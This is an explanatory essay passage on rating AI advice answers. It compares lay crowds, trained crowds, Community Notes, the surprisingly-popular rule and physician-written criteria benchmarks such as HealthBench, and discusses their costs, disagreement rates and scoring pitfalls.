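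Studies also need to report results by field. Elhassan and colleagues classed 90% of AI answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as dangerous, compared with 4% of those about reproductive health. They counted any answer that failed on accuracy as dangerous. That definition is too broad for this test because, although misreading an electrocardiogram can kill someone, many factual mistakes are harmless.

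### Lay crowds that come close to experts

Some lay crowds do nearly as well as experts, but their organisers do much more than count votes. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of news articles after reading only the headline and opening. Half of them also saw the publisher's name. Facebook's software had selected the 207 articles as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average.

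When participants could see the publisher's name, the average rating of just eight people, balanced by political party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 people it was 0.66, which looks better than a professional. But an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them. If each pair of fact-checkers has a correlation of 0.62, a fourth fact-checker's correlation with the average would be

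$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.62)/3}} \approx 0.72$$

The crowd was therefore probably a little worse than one more professional, which is still impressive for people who did no research. It was most reliable where the answer was clear. A crowd of 26 rated a true article higher than an untrue or doubtful one over 90% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% when they weren't.

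Agreement was lower for more recent news. In *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel et al., 2021), ordinary people and fact-checkers evaluated 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting nor machine learning applied to the lay ratings matched the professionals. Both methods worked best with ratings from people who knew a lot about politics, so a representative crowd isn't always the best one.

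Lay judges also had trouble judging the severity of false health claims. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, had ten paid workers rate each of 60 statements about COVID-19 on the fact-checking site PolitiFact's scale. Workers had to give a source and a written reason, and the researchers rejected those who failed checks with obvious answers. Average ratings rose with the experts' verdicts, but workers couldn't distinguish statements that PolitiFact called "false" from those it called "pants on fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. A crowd may therefore recognise false advice without being able to tell which is worst, although the study had only ten statements per category and could easily have missed a modest difference.

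Soprano's thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), which includes this work, concludes that lay judgments often match experts', but that the quality of lay judgments depends on timing and experience.

### Training and scoring the crowd

Organisers can also teach people the task and ignore those who do it badly. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2023) used a phone app where people label medical data to compete for small cash prizes. Players looked for B-lines, bright streaks on a lung ultrasound that can be a sign of fluid. They could study worked examples, and after each guess the app showed them the current label, if there was one. Of 426 players, only 114 were accurate enough for their opinions to count.

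| Test clips | Crowd matched the experts' majority | Average single expert did |
|---|---|---|
| All 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| No B-lines | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The crowd matched experts overall, but it got half of the clips with separate B-lines wrong. Those clips made up 18% of the test, and 70% of clips had no B-lines, so someone who always answered "none" would have scored 70%. With the three categories weighted equally, the crowd scored 76% and the experts 78%. As in the example with dangerous answers, weak performance on a small group did not show in the average, although with about 36 such clips the gap could be due to chance.

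About half of the players whose opinions counted reported some medical experience, so this wasn't an ordinary lay crowd. Several of the researchers work for or own shares in the company behind the app, which gives them a reason to emphasise the overall result.

### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users add context to misleading posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors rate proposed notes, and the software models each rating as

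$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from voting patterns. A note that only one side likes gets its support from the last term. The software publishes notes with a high *i*ₙ, the part of their support that viewpoint doesn't explain.

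In a research letter in *JAMA* (2024), Matthew Allen, Desai and colleagues assessed 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. This is a good record on a subject that attracts misinformation. But the researchers didn't grade the notes that raters rejected, so the figure doesn't show how well the ratings separated accurate notes from inaccurate ones.

The method is also better suited to partisan disputes than to advice about burns. If people on the left and right both mistakenly believe that ice is good for a burn, a note recommending ice will win support from both sides.

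### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will choose it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to say yes too. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them also expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the rule selects it.

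The same could work for the burn. Suppose 65% of people choose ice and predict that 85% will do so. The other 35% choose cool water but, knowing that ice is a common mistake, predict that 75% will choose ice. The average prediction for ice is

$$0.65 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 75\% = 81.5\%$$

Only 65% actually chose ice, so water is the surprisingly popular answer.

The rule depends on the informed minority knowing they are a minority. If the people who chose water had predicted that only 25% would choose ice, the average prediction would have been 64%, and the rule would have picked ice. The rule also can't help if nobody knows the answer. Across the researchers' tests, which included general knowledge questions and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, it made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority.

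Existing votes can't be converted into this form, because sites never asked voters what they expected others to choose. Open voting also lacks most of the other safeguards these crowds have. Fact-checking panels and ultrasound players answer a question about accuracy, whereas an upvote can mean almost anything. The organisers of these crowds assign the items, so a group of enthusiasts can't flood one answer with votes. They can also discard the opinions of people who wrongly answer questions with known answers. An advice site could adopt some of these safeguards by asking randomly chosen readers, before they see the score, which of two answers is safer.

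### Criteria written by experts

Experts can list what a good answer to a question should contain, and software can check any number of answers against that list, so the experts don't have to rate every answer themselves.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) works this way. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the positive points available.

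For the burn, an invented list might give 8 points for recommending cool running water, 4 for saying when to see a doctor and 3 for clear instructions, and deduct 6 for recommending ice. A reply that only recommends water scores 8/15, or 53%. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but then suggests finishing with ice scores (15 − 6)/15, or 60%. The more dangerous reply scores higher because its additional good points outweigh the penalty. A developer could prevent this by making the penalty for ice much larger or by rejecting any answer that recommends it.

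Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases, each usually judged by two physicians, and found disagreement in 22.5% of them. Much of the agreement in the other 77.5% would be expected by chance, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would agree on about 65% of cases, so the observed agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

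Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so adding more experts to each case should help more than searching for ideal ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

Supplying missing facts would therefore raise the agreement ceiling somewhat, but it could spoil the test of lay preference. If the dismissed shop assistant's question already says that she lives in Montana, nobody can find out whether lay readers would have favoured a reply that asked where she lives. A developer could test such questions both with and without the missing facts.

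HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is aimed at clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases, the criteria physicians wrote for them, and a score that adjusts for length so that models don't gain points by writing more. At least three physicians reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that OpenAI's model beat human physicians on the test.

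The results of such comparisons depend partly on what earns points. Zheng and colleagues gave each of their 2,500 cases 30 criteria. Physicians' answers to a sample of cases met only 34% of the criteria, while the best AI model met 52% across the full test. Busy doctors may leave out what they consider obvious, and a list of 30 items favours complete answers. The models met 60% of general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of those specific to the patient's case. All 30 criteria carry equal weight, so omitting a warning about a drug interaction can lower the score no more than omitting a courtesy. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to add penalties for unsafe advice.

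### Dividing the work

Lay people are still the best judges of whether they can understand an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate AI answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how much they trusted them.

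The physicians saw clear differences between the three AI models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A developer with only a single overall rating couldn't have seen that conflict or known to ask the model to explain the same advice more simply. The sample is small, and the researchers capped the length of one model's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

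Asking the same people to rate several qualities separately is less useful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on a standard test, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher, at 93.0. Annotators who can't tell whether an answer is correct will add little by rating its correctness separately.

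*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested whether reward models could predict which of two research ideas a scientist would rate higher for feasibility, probability or novelty. The best general model was right 49% to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Training on the scientists' ratings raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, and training on all three qualities together didn't lower accuracy on any of them.

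A site that wants many ratings may have to accept less detailed ones. Hoang and colleagues let contributors to their video-rating site compare videos on qualities such as "reliable and not misleading" and "layman-friendly", and say how confident they are in each judgment. But the site shows newcomers only one general question, whether a video should be widely recommended, because a long form might put them off.

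Once a developer has separate expert and lay judgments, the safest way to combine them is to filter for correctness first. The developer rejects wrong or dangerous answers using experts' criteria, or automatic tests for code, then ranks the rest by lay preference for clarity, tone and usefulness. Adding the scores instead would let an answer's charm offset its errors, as in the burn example.

A filter doesn't have to be perfect to help. When the reward model in the earlier burn example chose from 64 answers, it picked a correct one only 27% of the time, because 2% of the answers were wrong but very appealing. Suppose a filter removes 95% of wrong answers and no correct ones. Appealing wrong answers then make up 0.1% of what the model writes, and the chosen answer is correct with probability

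$$0.999^{64} \approx 94\%$$

But this falls to 37% when there are 1,000 answers to choose from. The harder a developer optimises for lay approval, the more likely the system is to select answers the filter wrongly let through, so experts need to keep checking the winning answers.

### What expert judgment costs

Good criteria take a long time to write. Zheng and colleagues report that each case took physicians 8 to 16 hours, plus 2 to 4 hours of independent review. The total cost was about 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case. That is only 40 to 46 yuan (roughly $6) an hour, so the same work would cost far more where doctors earn more.

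The ultrasound contest paid $1,100 in prizes to label 2,384 clips, about 46 cents each, but it also needed six experts, who spent an average of 1.7 hours each labelling the 393 clips used for training and testing. Lay labels are cheapest when a little expert work is enough to train and check a large crowd. This is easier with ultrasound clips, where labellers answer the same question each time, than with legal problems, which depend on different laws and facts.

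Criteria have one cost advantage over preference labels. A label applies to one pair of answers, while a list of criteria can be reused for every new answer to the same question until the medical advice or the law changes. Developers can also focus expert time on questions where mistakes are most serious. They might pay for expert criteria on stopping medication or missing a court deadline, and use lay ratings for advice on removing wine stains.

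### Experts' blind spots and interests

Besides sharing some mistakes, experts have interests of their own. A doctor who marks down any answer that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor may be protecting patients, the profession or both. Under the general principles behind the Chinese criteria, the system should not replace licensed doctors, should prefer Chinese guidelines and should avoid drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. These principles combine medical judgment with national policy. However, the same list discourages telling people to "consult a physician" instead of giving them a real answer.

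People may also distrust experts, whether or not the experts are right. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. People who hold this view could be more willing to accept the judgment of a politically balanced crowd, even if it were slightly less accurate.

Some disagreements between lay people and experts are about priorities rather than facts. A cardiologist knows how much a blood-pressure drug reduces the risk of stroke, but has to learn from the patient how much the dizziness it causes interferes with work. An answer that explains the risk and suggests asking about another drug may suit the patient better than an equally accurate one that only says to keep taking the tablets. Letting experts decide which answer is best overall would give them authority over the patient's priorities as well as the medical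 facts.

The test can also help find experts' mistakes. A developer could take the pairs on which a large lay majority disagreed with the panel and collect the lay raters' reasons. The developer could then show both answers and the reasons to new experts from a different background, without revealing which answer the first panel preferred. For a question about a rare disease, the new experts might include a specialist nurse and a researcher as well as another doctor. If they often agree with the lay majority, the first panel's judgments need correcting before anyone uses them to train a model.
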